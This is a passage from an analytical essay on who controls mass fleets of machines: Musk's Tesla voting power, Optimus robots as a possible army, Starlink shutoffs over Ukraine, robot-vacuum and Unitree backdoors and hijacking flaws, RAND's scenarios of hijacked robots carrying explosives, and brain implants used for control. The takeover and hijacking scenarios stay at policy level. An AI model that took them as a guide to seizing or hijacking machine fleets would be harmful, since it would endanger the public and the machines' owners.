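| 56% (possible merger with SpaceX) | impossible | impossible |

By this measure, Musk is right that he could still lose his job at 25%. It would take a scandal or a collapse in the business to turn nearly three-quarters of the other votes against him, but he presumably means something that serious by "crazy".

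In practice, shareholders can remove a chief executive only slowly, through the board, because only three of its nine seats come up for election each year. On 3 December 2026 shareholders re-elected Musk, the chair Robyn Denholm and JB Straubel to terms that run until 2029. Opponents could win three seats in 2027 and three more in 2028, but they would not have a majority until 2028. The existing directors could dismiss Musk much sooner, but his brother is one of them, and critics have long doubted the independence of others.

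A proposal to elect Tesla's whole board every year won 54% of the votes cast in November 2025, according to UA.News' *Tesla shareholders vote on re-election of chair Denholm* (2026), but it did not bind the board. Tesla replied that it can change its governing documents only with the support of two-thirds of all outstanding shares, including those whose owners don't vote. This rule makes Musk's stake matter more than it would in an ordinary election. With 19.8% of the shares, he can block such a change unless turnout reaches about 86% and every other voter is in favour. At 13%, his opponents would have needed turnout of about 80% and almost complete agreement among the other voters.

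The last row of the table covers SpaceX, the rocket company Musk also runs, where he has about 85% of the votes because some shares carry ten votes each. Analysts at Barclays estimated that if SpaceX bought Tesla, Musk might own 37% of the combined company and have 56% of its votes, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*. The other shareholders could then never outvote him, so he would no longer meet his own condition that they be able to remove him.

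Committees at Tesla and SpaceX are studying a merger, but Denholm told the December meeting that they had not agreed on one and might never. Musk has said that holders of a majority of Tesla's outstanding shares would have to approve it. IBTimes UK's *Experts Call Elon Musk's 'Enormous Robot Army' a Total Distraction* explains that if SpaceX bought Tesla, Musk could earn parts of his pay award from market value alone, without delivering any robots. Charles Elson, a corporate governance scholar, thinks the pay plan distracts from the real story, which he calls "complete control".

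### What shareholders cannot do

If Tesla had sold 100,000 robots to warehouses and Musk told his engineers to give him a hidden way to command them, the shareholders could not send the robots an instruction or inspect the next software version. They might not learn about the hidden command for years. If they did, they could sue, sell their shares or vote against directors at the next annual meeting. The engineers could tell the press or refuse to write the code, and the law might punish everyone involved, but none of that would depend on whether Musk had 13% or 25% of the votes.

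Musk's votes matter because they help him keep his job, which lets him direct the people who write the robots' software. Voting him out would not end his control of the robots until the staff in charge of software updates started taking orders from his successor.

Musk's worry is reasonable in one respect. If he built a powerful fleet and then lost his position, someone less careful might take control of the robots. He has often warned that AI could be dangerous, and he may sincerely believe that the robots would be safer with him. But anyone who held such power could use the same reasoning to resist being replaced.

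### The robots Tesla has built

Tesla's robot fleet is still small. Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had started making Optimus on high-volume production lines in Fremont, California, where it used to build cars. It called these its first production-quality robots, but Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) points out that it did not say how many there were. Musk expects to reach 20,000 a week in "at least a year, maybe a little more". At that rate, Tesla would build more humanoids in two weeks than the world shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

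The Fremont line should eventually produce a million robots a year, and Tesla is building a second factory in Austin, Texas, with a planned capacity of 10 million, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026). But Musk doesn't expect the first deliveries to outside customers until late 2027. He gives hands, durability and AI as the reasons, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). Musk says Tesla still has work to do before the robot can handle open-ended tasks, and the company is building an "Optimus Academy" where robots will practise and produce training data.

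*Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) adds that engineers still have to sort out about 10,000 components and production parts, and that Chinese restrictions limit the supply of rare-earth magnets used in electric motors. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports that Musk said at the December meeting he expected Tesla to be making a useful robot at scale around the last quarter of 2027, and guessed that Optimus might one day bring in 80% of the company's revenue.

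### Turning workers into soldiers

RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts how new technologies displace old ones, argues that a million working robots, whether Tesla's or anyone else's, could almost become an army. Its *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) claims that the abilities of a workforce and an army "overlap almost completely". A robot that stocks shelves could guard a perimeter or carry supplies for troops if it had the right software and equipment. It would need no recruitment or basic training, and its commander could send it into danger without risking a citizen's life. Any country with enough robots to run its economy would therefore have a reserve larger than any human army in history.

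Armies have already armed commercial robot designs. RethinkX mentions that the US Marine Corps has tested a four-legged robot with an anti-tank rocket launcher and that China's military showed a robot dog with a rifle during a 2024 exercise in Cambodia. Several armies have modified robots made by Unitree, which says it did not authorise the changes. These cases show that soldiers can arm a robot they possess, but they are little evidence of whether someone could convert thousands of robots at once while those robots were working for other people.

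RethinkX's comparison with the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft, also suggests a slower process than an afternoon's software update. Ford began building its bomber plant at Willow Run in 1941 and, even with the government's full support, reached its peak of about one aircraft an hour only in 1944. The think tank says that by "army" it means the capacity for one, and that combat use would still require weapons, tougher machines and secure command.

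Arming the robots may be the easier part in the United States, where civilians own hundreds of millions of guns made for human hands. A robot with good hands could in principle use them, though Tesla finds hands the hardest thing to build. Unarmed robots could also block a door, follow someone home or carry a protester away.

The amount of electricity a robot fleet needs would limit it less than one might expect. Tesla's 2022 prototype had a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery. If a million robots each used two such charges a day, they would draw about 190 megawatts on average, roughly a fifth of the output of a large nuclear reactor. But they would have to keep returning to chargers, mostly in buildings owned by others, and a customer who saw his robots walking out could lock the door or switch off the power.

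Robots also break down. Suppose each one needs one repair a month and a technician can do five a day. A million robots would need about 6,700 technicians, and more if people were shooting at the machines. A factory can stop a robot with a worn finger and wait for a part, but a force trying to hold a city would have to move spare hands and motors through streets full of hostile people.

A company that turned its robots on the public would also face the state's forces. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, with tanks, aircraft and their own communications. A million unarmoured humanoids scattered among thousands of customers would probably lose to them quickly. The government could also arrest the executives and order telephone companies to cut the robots' connections.

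However, a coup can succeed without defeating the army if the generals stay out, so a few hundred reliable robots in the right building might be more useful than a million in warehouses. A president is better placed than the head of a car company to keep the generals out. The civilian fleet seems most dangerous when a government can take it over, or when its maker and a ruler work together. RethinkX lists the seizure of privately owned robots among the problems that need safeguards from the start.

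### Robots that build robots

Parts and repairs would be a much smaller obstacle if general-purpose robots could do the jobs in a robot factory. A small group with such robots might then build millions more, arm them and use them to force the rest of the population to obey.

If the number of robots doubles every *d* years, *N* robots become *N* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* years. A group that starts with 1,000 and doubles them every year has 32,000 after five years and 1,024,000 after ten. It passes a million in five years if doubling takes six months, and in twenty years if doubling takes two years.

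Doubling every year is slower than it sounds. At Tesla's target of 20,000 robots a week, an ordinary factory with human staff would build more than a million in a year. Doubling would also be hard to hide. In the tenth year the group would have to build 512,000 robots, or nearly 10,000 a week, and find enough magnets, chips and batteries for all of them. Robots that can assemble a motor still need a magnet to put in it, so the growth rate depends on mines and chip factories as well as on the robots' labour. Unless robots ran those too, the group would depend on suppliers, who could notice the orders or stop filling them.

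Robots that build robots would matter more because a factory might then need only a few dozen people instead of thousands, leaving fewer workers who could strike or raise the alarm.

One objection to the scenario is that anyone able to buy the first factory and secure its supplies must already be powerful. Robots would then mostly strengthen people who had gained power by other means, and manual workers might lose their influence gradually as machines took their jobs. The objection seems right about an unknown group starting with 1,000 robots, but it is less reassuring about a government or a large robot maker, which would already have the factory and the supplies.

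### Musk's forecast of 100 billion robots

In a September 2026 interview with the finance channel of China's state broadcaster, Musk predicted at least a billion humanoid robots within ten years (reported in Jin 2026, *Миллиард роботов в течение 10 лет, 100 миллиардов — через 20 лет*). He said that if the number then roughly doubled each year, it would reach 10 billion after 15 years and 100 billion after 20.

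Those figures are inconsistent. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion robots takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings, which would take less than seven years if the number doubled every year. Musk allowed ten years, which implies doubling every year and a half. He may have been rounding or allowing for slower growth later.

The first billion is the more doubtful part. Reaching it from the 38,000 humanoids that makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026 would take nearly 15 doublings in ten years, or one about every eight months. Shipments grew that fast over the past year, but from a very small base. Even if annual shipments reached IDC's forecast of 750,000 in 2030 and then doubled every year, makers would have shipped about 95 million robots from 2030 through 2036, roughly a tenth of Musk's figure. Musk also has a financial reason to be optimistic, since his pay award depends on a market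 value that Tesla is unlikely to reach by selling cars alone.

In the same interview he said that one person would eventually be able to direct hundreds, thousands or even tens of thousands of physical robots and digital agents. In the headline of Jin's article, this became a claim that every person could direct thousands of robots. That would be impossible with physical robots even at Musk's highest figure of 100 billion, which is about 11 for each of some 9 billion people. If each person in charge directed 10,000 robots, 10 million people, or about one in 900, could direct all 100 billion. At the same ratio, 100 people could direct the million robots that Tesla plans to build in Fremont each year.

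## Starlink and household robots: many machines, one switch

A warehouse that buys an Optimus robot will own it, but the robot will probably keep getting its software from Tesla. Phones, cars, satellite dishes and vacuum cleaners already work this way, so a company can change or stop machines that belong to millions of other people. Ukraine's army learned in battle how much depends on such a company, and owners of household robots have learned it with less serious consequences.

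### How a maker keeps control of a machine it has sold

Before a robot leaves the factory, its maker usually creates a pair of related numbers called keys. The maker keeps the private key secret and stores the public key in a part of the robot's memory that nobody can easily alter. An update then typically goes through these steps.

1. The maker writes new software and runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the software changes the fingerprint completely.
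2. The maker uses the private key to turn that fingerprint into a signature.
3. The robot contacts the maker's servers, perhaps every few hours, and reports its serial number, its software version and often its condition.
4. If the maker wants that robot to have the new version, the server sends the software and the signature.
5. The robot works out the fingerprint for itself and uses the public key to check the signature. In practice only the holder of the private key could have produced a match, so the robot rejects software from anyone else.
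6. The robot installs the new version, restarts, and often refuses to go back to the old one.

The maker updates the robot's software without the owner's involvement, though the owner may be able to postpone the restart. Because each robot transmits its serial number, the maker can send one version to most customers and a different one to a single city or customer.

This design lets a maker repair a dangerous fault in every machine within days, and it stops criminals from installing their own software. But owners don't have the private key either, so it stops them too.

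A maker may not need a software update to stop its machines. Many household robots receive their orders through the maker's servers, and other machines are useless without a network that the maker runs, so the company can stop either kind by cutting off service.

### Starlink over Kherson and Crimea

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by Musk's company SpaceX. Customers connect through terminals about the size of a pizza box. By April 2025, Ukraine had received more than 50,000 of them from SpaceX and from donors including Poland, Germany and the United States. SpaceX decides where the terminals work, even though Ukrainian soldiers carry them.

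In late September 2022, Ukraine was trying to retake the Kherson region from Russia. The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that Musk told Michael Nicolls, a senior engineer in California, to cut coverage over areas that included Kherson and part of Donetsk. Nicolls told his colleagues, "We have to do this," and they switched off at least a hundred terminals. Drones tracking Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said the outage was why troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine still took Beryslav and the city of Kherson that autumn.

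SpaceX calls the report inaccurate but has not named an error. Musk had written a few months earlier, "We would never do such a thing." The evidence for the outage is good, since people at the front described it and some newspapers reported it at the time. The claim that Musk personally ordered it depends on three unnamed people who knew of the order. They believed he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear attack, a worry that some senior American officials shared. Reuters could not establish how long the outage lasted.

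People often confuse this with an episode in Crimea the same month. Walter Isaacson claimed in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable its coverage there to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. Refusing to extend a service is easier to defend than cutting it off during a battle, but either way Ukraine had to plan the attack around one businessman's decision.

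SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly in February 2023 that the company had never meant Ukraine to use Starlink for offensive purposes and had taken steps to prevent some uses, including drone attacks.

Some Starlink employees were shocked by the order over Kherson, but the engineers carried it out rather than refuse. The soldiers who held back in Seoul could see the people they were supposed to drag away, whereas the engineers saw a map in an office thousands of miles from the fighting. They may also have agreed with Musk about the nuclear risk. In any case, the order needed only a few people to cooperate.

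### Starlink in 2026

In February 2026 SpaceX used the same power on Ukraine's behalf. Russian troops had obtained terminals despite American sanctions and mounted some on attack drones. SpaceX and the Ukrainian government drew up a whitelist of approved terminals, and SpaceX blocked the rest. Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026), in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*, quote an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister who said that Russian command had collapsed. But in The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*, one officer said that Russian assaults had slowed, two had noticed no difference, and a drone operator thought the block would gain Ukraine a few weeks. The block also cut off some Ukrainian units that had not registered their terminals. One officer lost contact with two combat positions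 until her unit brought in a different system.

The next restriction hurt Ukraine. On the morning of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drone operators began to have trouble with Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Ordinary terminals on drones work at up to about 160 kilometres an hour, which is too slow for some missions. Starshield normally works at higher speeds, but now it too was failing above that limit. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) describes a video of two drones that climbed, lost their connection and could not go on. According to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink back to normal after week of throttling*, the limits also made it harder to intercept Russian attack drones. Full-speed connections returned on 24 October.

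Nobody has admitted giving the order. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that it came from the White House (Banco and Slattery, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). One senior official told Reuters that it did not come from the president (cited in Meduza, *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House*, 2026), while other sources told Axios that the administration had nothing to do with it. Musk said the US authorities own and control Starshield. But the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the limits himself (cited in The Brussels Times, *Ukraine still reports issues with Starshield, despite Trump announcing restoration of access*), and CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink* also attributes the disruption to him. President Trump denied making the decision and said people should not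 blame Musk for it.

These reports could all be partly right, since an official might have asked for the limits and Musk might then have told his engineers to impose them. American administrations have asked SpaceX several times before to turn Starlink on or off in various countries, according to Reuters' sources. Ukraine evidently thinks Washington has a say. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* reports President Zelensky's statement that his defence ministry sought American approval, and over $1 billion, to use Starlink over Russian territory.

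This confusion is a political problem. When a general sends tanks into a capital, people can at least see whose tanks they are. Ukraine's government spent ten days negotiating over a restriction without knowing for certain who had imposed it, and a court or parliament would have had the same difficulty deciding whom to question.

### A veto is less than rule

The Kherson order, if Reuters is right, gave Musk, a private citizen, a veto over part of a state's military operations. But SpaceX also depends on governments, so Martha Lane Fox, a member of Britain's House of Lords, exaggerated when she complained that control of Starlink "rests solely with Musk". When Trump and Musk quarrelled in 2025, Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts with the United States, worth about $22 billion. Musk in turn threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, but soon withdrew the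 threat.

The power to block an action is also much weaker than the power to govern. Musk could keep Ukrainian drones from flying over Kherson, but he could not order a Ukrainian brigade to advance, nor could he collect taxes or arrest a mayor. Those who are cut off can also adapt. Ukraine took Kherson anyway, and Russian units went back to radios. Each time a company uses the switch, it gives customers another reason to buy from someone else, although a pro-Kremlin blogger admitted in February that Russia had no alternatives "at all, right now".

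However, the holder of a veto can demand something in return for not using it. The Financial Times reported that, the week before the October restrictions, the United States had threatened to stop sharing intelligence and to block arms deliveries unless Ukraine stopped attacking Russian oil refineries. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, thought the Starshield limits were obviously part of the same dispute. No one has proved this, but if the limits were meant as pressure, the aim was to change what Ukraine's government did, which is closer to governing than an ordinary refusal of service.

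Household robots could give their maker more power over owners than Starlink has. The worst Starlink can do to a terminal's owner is cut off his connection, which makes the terminal useless. A company that can change a robot's software can also make the robot act against its owner.

### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

Early in 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his Romo, a robot vacuum made by the Chinese company DJI, with a video game controller. He found that he could reach almost 7,000 other Romos in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras, turn on their microphones and assemble floor plans of strangers' homes, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that the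 flaw allowed remote control of the machines. Azdoufal did not exploit the flaw but told the technology site The Verge, which contacted DJI.

Thousands of households each owned a vacuum or two, but this dispersed ownership gave no protection because all the machines relied on the same servers, where the fault was. A testing company had certified in 2025 that the Romo met a European security standard, which includes secure software updates, according to DJI's *Security Audits & Certifications*. Secure updates can keep forged software off a robot, but they evidently do not prevent a stranger from gaining access to its camera.

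DJI responded quickly, but its account is disputed. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that the company found the problem itself in late January, that two outside researchers then reported it, and that there was no sign of misuse of customers' data. But The Verge reports that the first repairs did not fully work, and Galaxus gives 11 February as the date DJI finally closed the gap. DJI fixed another flaw, involving the PIN code, by the end of February and paid a researcher $30,000, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

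Owners did not have to do anything to get the repair. That is the best argument for leaving this power with makers, since most owners of the 7,000 vacuums would never have fixed theirs by hand. But TechSpot notes that a maker's own employees may have the kind of access that Azdoufal stumbled upon. The repair kept strangers out but did not change DJI's own access.

### Unitree's dogs and humanoids

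The Romo has wheels and a brush, so even a malicious intruder could do little with it except spy. Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids can walk, and some have arms. In April 2025, Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that two researchers had found an apparent backdoor, a hidden way in, on the company's Go1 dog. It let anyone spy on customers around the world.

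That September, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reported that Unitree's G1 humanoid stayed connected to outside servers and sent them audio, images, maps of its surroundings and joint readings without telling the owner or asking for consent. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a review by the Czech university institute CIIRC CTU, says the robot sent reports every 300 seconds. The researchers who examined the G1 work for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security and so benefits from the alarm, but they published technical evidence that others can check. It is also normal for connected products to send data to their manufacturers. The evidence proves that Unitree could learn a great deal about where its robots are and what is around them, but not that anyone in China was watching.

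That month researchers also found a flaw that let an attacker take over several Unitree models, according to IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The security firm Recorded Future (2026) says one hijacked robot could infect others nearby. One of the researchers, Andreas Makris, tried to warn police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a model with the flaw, but got no answer. In December speakers at a conference of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, said they had been able to take over any G1 connected to the internet.

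Unitree was slower than DJI to respond. The researchers first wrote to the company in May 2025, and according to Red Hot Cyber, it stopped replying in July. After they went public, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates. Until those arrived, customers were probably safest keeping their robots off the internet.

The flaws these researchers found show that someone the maker never chose can gain control of a central channel built for the maker's convenience. None of the researchers found evidence that a maker was secretly building a robot army. Most of the flaws look like the ordinary carelessness of companies in a hurry. Makris was unsure whether Unitree's were negligent or deliberate, though the difference may not matter to the owner of a hijacked robot.

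### RAND on hijacked robots

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND warned of this danger on a far larger scale in the same month as the G1 study. They treat a hijacked robot as an "insider threat", meaning an attacker already inside the home, office or refinery. Their table sorts the possible harm by who gives the orders.

| Who directs the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophe |
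|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, key staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency of people, AI and robots | General warfare by people, AI and robots |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several attacks with mass casualties |
| Individuals | Stalking people and their families, extortion | Single or occasional assaults | One attack with mass casualties | None listed |

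In their most detailed example, hijacked robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Driverless trucks block the highways to fire engines, and automated locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container traffic. Repairs might be slow if robots had already replaced many of the workers who knew how to do them.

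The claim that millions of robots may be one software update away from serving an adversary implies that an attacker could get into a great many robots at once and that the robots could then do something terrible. The DJI and Unitree cases make the first point easy to believe. For the second, RAND assumes robots that move well, have skilful hands and carry enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. A software update can't give a robot better hands, so today's humanoids would be poor insurgents however good their new software was.

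RAND would start with the robots' design, leaving out any ability that a job does not need, because an intruder can do far less damage with a vacuum cleaner than with a humanoid. A robot that only inspects pipes does not need hands, and one that helps old people out of bed can have a weak grip. The paper would ask makers to justify each added ability, and would keep even vacuum cleaners out of military command centres and the Oval Office. It also considers banning AGI from robots' control software, in favour of narrower programs for moving about and doing a set task.

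Specialised robots would limit the damage, but the market is moving towards humanoids, which customers want because one machine might do many jobs. RAND admits that few if any of its restrictions come without an economic cost. Firms could also comply with the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors could hardly examine millions of machines. Specialisation would also leave some political uses in place, since the delivery boxes that blocked a city's bridges in an earlier example did so without hands.

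Another option is to make security measures compulsory. RAND suggests that robots might accept updates only while plugged in at an authorised charging station, and might ignore all wireless signals except those from an authorised controller. They might also carry a receiver that lets the authorities order them to keep away from a place or shut down safely. Requiring a wired connection for updates would prevent anyone from changing a robot's software while it was working. But it would not delay a hostile update for long if most robots charged every night, and an attacker could write software that worked normally for a month before doing harm.

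All these measures assume that whoever is authorised to control the robots can be trusted. They would have stopped Azdoufal, but not a maker that signed a harmful update itself or was forced to by a government. A shutdown receiver would even create a new central switch that a president could use to disable his opponents' robots. RAND considers attacks on the United States by outsiders and criminals, so it says little about an American company or government misusing the fleet. It also leaves out robots that a hostile state builds and sends to war. Software that owners could inspect and replace, or updates that needed more than one party's approval, would offer more protection against a disloyal maker.

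RAND's last concern is that if Chinese firms became the main suppliers of robots to the United States, Beijing could use the robots for spying and sabotage on a large scale. The concern is reasonable, because Chinese firms make most of the world's humanoids and the G1 sends so much data back to China. The paper recommends protecting American robot makers and their supply chains, doing more to set standards, and building institutions to oversee robots, like the US agencies for air safety, before there are too many robots to change.

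### Rules on foreign-made machines

The United States has since restricted foreign drones. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, put DJI on its Covered List of products it considers a risk to national security. New models on the list cannot get the approval they need for sale. DJI has appealed, arguing that the FCC identified no specific flaw, according to Drone News Africa (2026). The Romo is not sold in the United States because of these restrictions, according to TechSpot.

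DJI has also published an assessment of two of its drones by the security firm OnDefend, which found no clear evidence of hidden backdoors, no data leaving the United States and no workable way to hijack the aircraft. But OnDefend limited these findings to the period of its tests and recommended continued testing of software updates. The next update might change any of these findings, so approving a robot's software gives less lasting assurance than approving a car's brakes.

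An American rule on cars comes closer to regulating update authority. As the Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, the rule bars new passenger cars, starting with the 2027 model year, if their communications or self-driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control, even if the car itself comes from a friendly country. The European Union is more concerned with makers who neglect security. Its Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, requires makers of connected products to supply security updates, in many cases automatically, though owners must be able to opt out. That should mean fewer flaws like the Romo's, and it will also make it normal for makers to have a permanent channel to the machines they sell.

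An import limit alone does not affect machines already in use, which still get software from the same maker. It can also concentrate control at home. If a country replaced robots from five foreign makers with robots from one domestic firm, it would be safer from foreign governments but more exposed to that firm and to whoever governed the country. Most countries make no humanoids and will have to choose whose updates to accept, much as Ukraine chose a company from its most powerful ally for satellite internet.

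## Neuralink and control through brain-computer interfaces

Musk also founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants for paralysed people. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) like these could give power to several groups. A commander with an implant might direct more machines, and do so faster, than one with a keyboard. A company or government that could read or stimulate millions of brains might find out who was disloyal, or change what people wanted. People who relied on an implant might have to obey its maker because nobody else could keep it working.

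### What the implants do in late 2026

Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, got his implant in January 2024. By January 2026 the company had 21 participants, in trials that now span the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). On 25 November 2026 it put the number at "30+", according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). That day it also announced that the US Food and Drug Administration would let it start a pivotal trial in people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. A company normally needs a pivotal trial before it can apply to sell a device. No regulator has approved the implant for sale.

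A surgical robot places 1,024 electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that plans movement. When the user imagines moving a hand, neurons near the electrodes fire in a pattern. The implant sends the signals by Bluetooth to external software that turns them into cursor movements or commands (El Periódico, *Primera partida de ajedrez moviendo piezas solo con el pensamiento*, 2026).

Engineers usually measure cursor control in bits per second. If a screen shows *N* targets and the user makes *C* correct and *W* wrong selections in *t* seconds, the rate is log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *W*)/*t*. With 1,025 targets, one correct selection every second gives 10 bits per second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports Neuralink's claims that able-bodied people reach 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse and that a participant called Nick passed 10 in his first week. Popular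 Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that the best of three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford study reached 3.7.

Neuralink participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. One person in the company's speech trial reached 75 words a minute with a 5.8% error rate, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). That is about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Both speeds are the company's own figures for some of its best users. A research team outside Neuralink recorded 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

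Some participants also move physical objects. Nick has fed himself with a robotic arm, and Arbaugh moved real chess pieces in front of an audience of robotics engineers in Boston. In June 2025 Musk promised that people with implants would be able to mentally enter an Optimus robot and control it remotely, according to Lenta.ru's *Илон Маск анонсировал управление роботами силой мысли* (2025). Neuralink does not seem to have shown anyone doing this yet.

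Neuralink's rivals use different methods. Synchron puts electrodes in a blood vessel near the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull but gives a weaker signal. It had implanted its device in about ten people by 2025. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims over 200 bits per second, but that figure measures how much information the company's hardware can carry, not how fast a patient can control a device. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, wants to use ultrasound instead of electrodes. It raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*, but a commercial product may be years or decades away.

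### Directing machines by thought

An implant would help an able-bodied commander run a bigger fleet only if it carried orders faster than hands or speech, and no current device clearly does. Choosing one of 10,000 robots and one of 100 possible orders takes log₂(10,000 × 100), or about 20 bits. At Nick's speed of about 10 bits per second, that takes two seconds, so giving every robot its own order, one at a time, would take about five and a half hours. At 1,000 bits per second it would take a little over three minutes, but nobody can think of 10,000 different orders that quickly. A commander who wants the robots to clear a square needs only one sentence if the robots can work out the details themselves.

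Neuralink's demonstrations suggest that the robots' autonomy matters more than the speed of the implant. In October 2026 the company showed that a participant could imagine saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an AI agent would carry it out on a computer, according to Infobae's *Neuralink logra que una persona se comunique por teléfono mediante señales cerebrales* (2026). The agent was Grok, from another of Musk's companies. This is a great gain for a man who can no longer speak or move, but someone who can talk could give an agent the same instruction aloud.

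The American military has been interested in this use of BCIs for years. Its research agency, DARPA, said in 2018 that a person with an implant had directed three simulated aircraft at once. An implant might help a pilot whose hands are busy, but a political leader can already give orders to a fleet by telephone.

### Reading and changing minds

A device that identified disloyal people would have to detect attitudes they were trying to hide, and one that made them loyal would have to change how they felt about a particular person or idea. Neuralink's current implants do neither, since they only record signals linked to movement and speech and do not stimulate the brain. The company calls its product Telepathy, but The Debrief points out that it cannot send one person's thoughts to another.

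Speech implants can pick up more than their users mean to say. Erin Kunz and colleagues reported in the journal *Cell* in 2025 that they could use electrodes in the brain's speech areas to decode sentences people only imagined saying, and sometimes numbers people counted silently without being asked to imagine speech. The team also built a safeguard that started decoding only after the user thought of a password. Users would rely on the implant's maker to keep that safeguard in place.

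For now, people can usually defeat a brain decoder by not cooperating. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas reconstructed the gist of stories from brain scans after each volunteer had spent about 16 hours in the scanner. The decoder worked badly on anyone else, and volunteers could block it by silently telling themselves a different story. Neuralink has since moved a cursor-control model from one participant to another with 99% of its settings unchanged, and the model worked better than the second participant's existing decoder, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. Political opinions are much harder to decode than hand movements, but future systems may need less cooperation from each person.

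Neuralink has collected more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, over 9,000 of them from its first participant. It wants to use federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everyone's raw data in one place. That would limit what a thief could steal from the company, but it wouldn't limit what the company could learn if it changed the software. The law professor Nita Farahany told WBUR (2024) that China was investing heavily in brain-computer interfaces and in ways to spy on or disable brains. The Harvard Independent warns that American firms might pass brain data to the US government in the name of national security.

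A government might find even an unreliable mind-reading device useful. In 2008 an Indian court convicted a woman of murder partly because a test using electrodes on her scalp supposedly showed that she remembered the crime. Many neuroscientists thought the test was worthless, and two years later India's Supreme Court ruled that police could not force such tests on suspects. A dictatorship's courts might not forbid this, and its citizens might censor themselves even if the device didn't work.

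Other implants do change people's feelings, though crudely. Well over 100,000 people have received deep brain stimulation, mostly for Parkinson's disease, and it occasionally alters their mood or makes them impulsive. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues treated a woman with severe depression by implanting a device that detected a pattern linked to her symptoms and automatically stimulated another part of her brain. It helped her greatly, but doctors had first spent about ten days mapping her responses, with her full cooperation. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) predicts that systems that both read from and write to the brain will become one of AI's most transformative uses within a decade, mainly for patients who cannot speak or move.

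### Whether implants could make a dictatorship permanent

Rafferty (2021) argues in the *Journal of Futures Studies* that BCIs could make totalitarian rule last indefinitely. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Dictatorships fall because of enemies at home or abroad.
2. BCIs could expose hidden dissent, punish it with pain or fear as soon as it arose, or stop people from feeling anger at the state at all.
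3. Nuclear weapons already deter invasion, so a dictatorship with both would be safe from both kinds of enemy.
4. Democracies would still sometimes turn into dictatorships, but no dictatorship would turn back.
5. Free countries would therefore disappear one by one.

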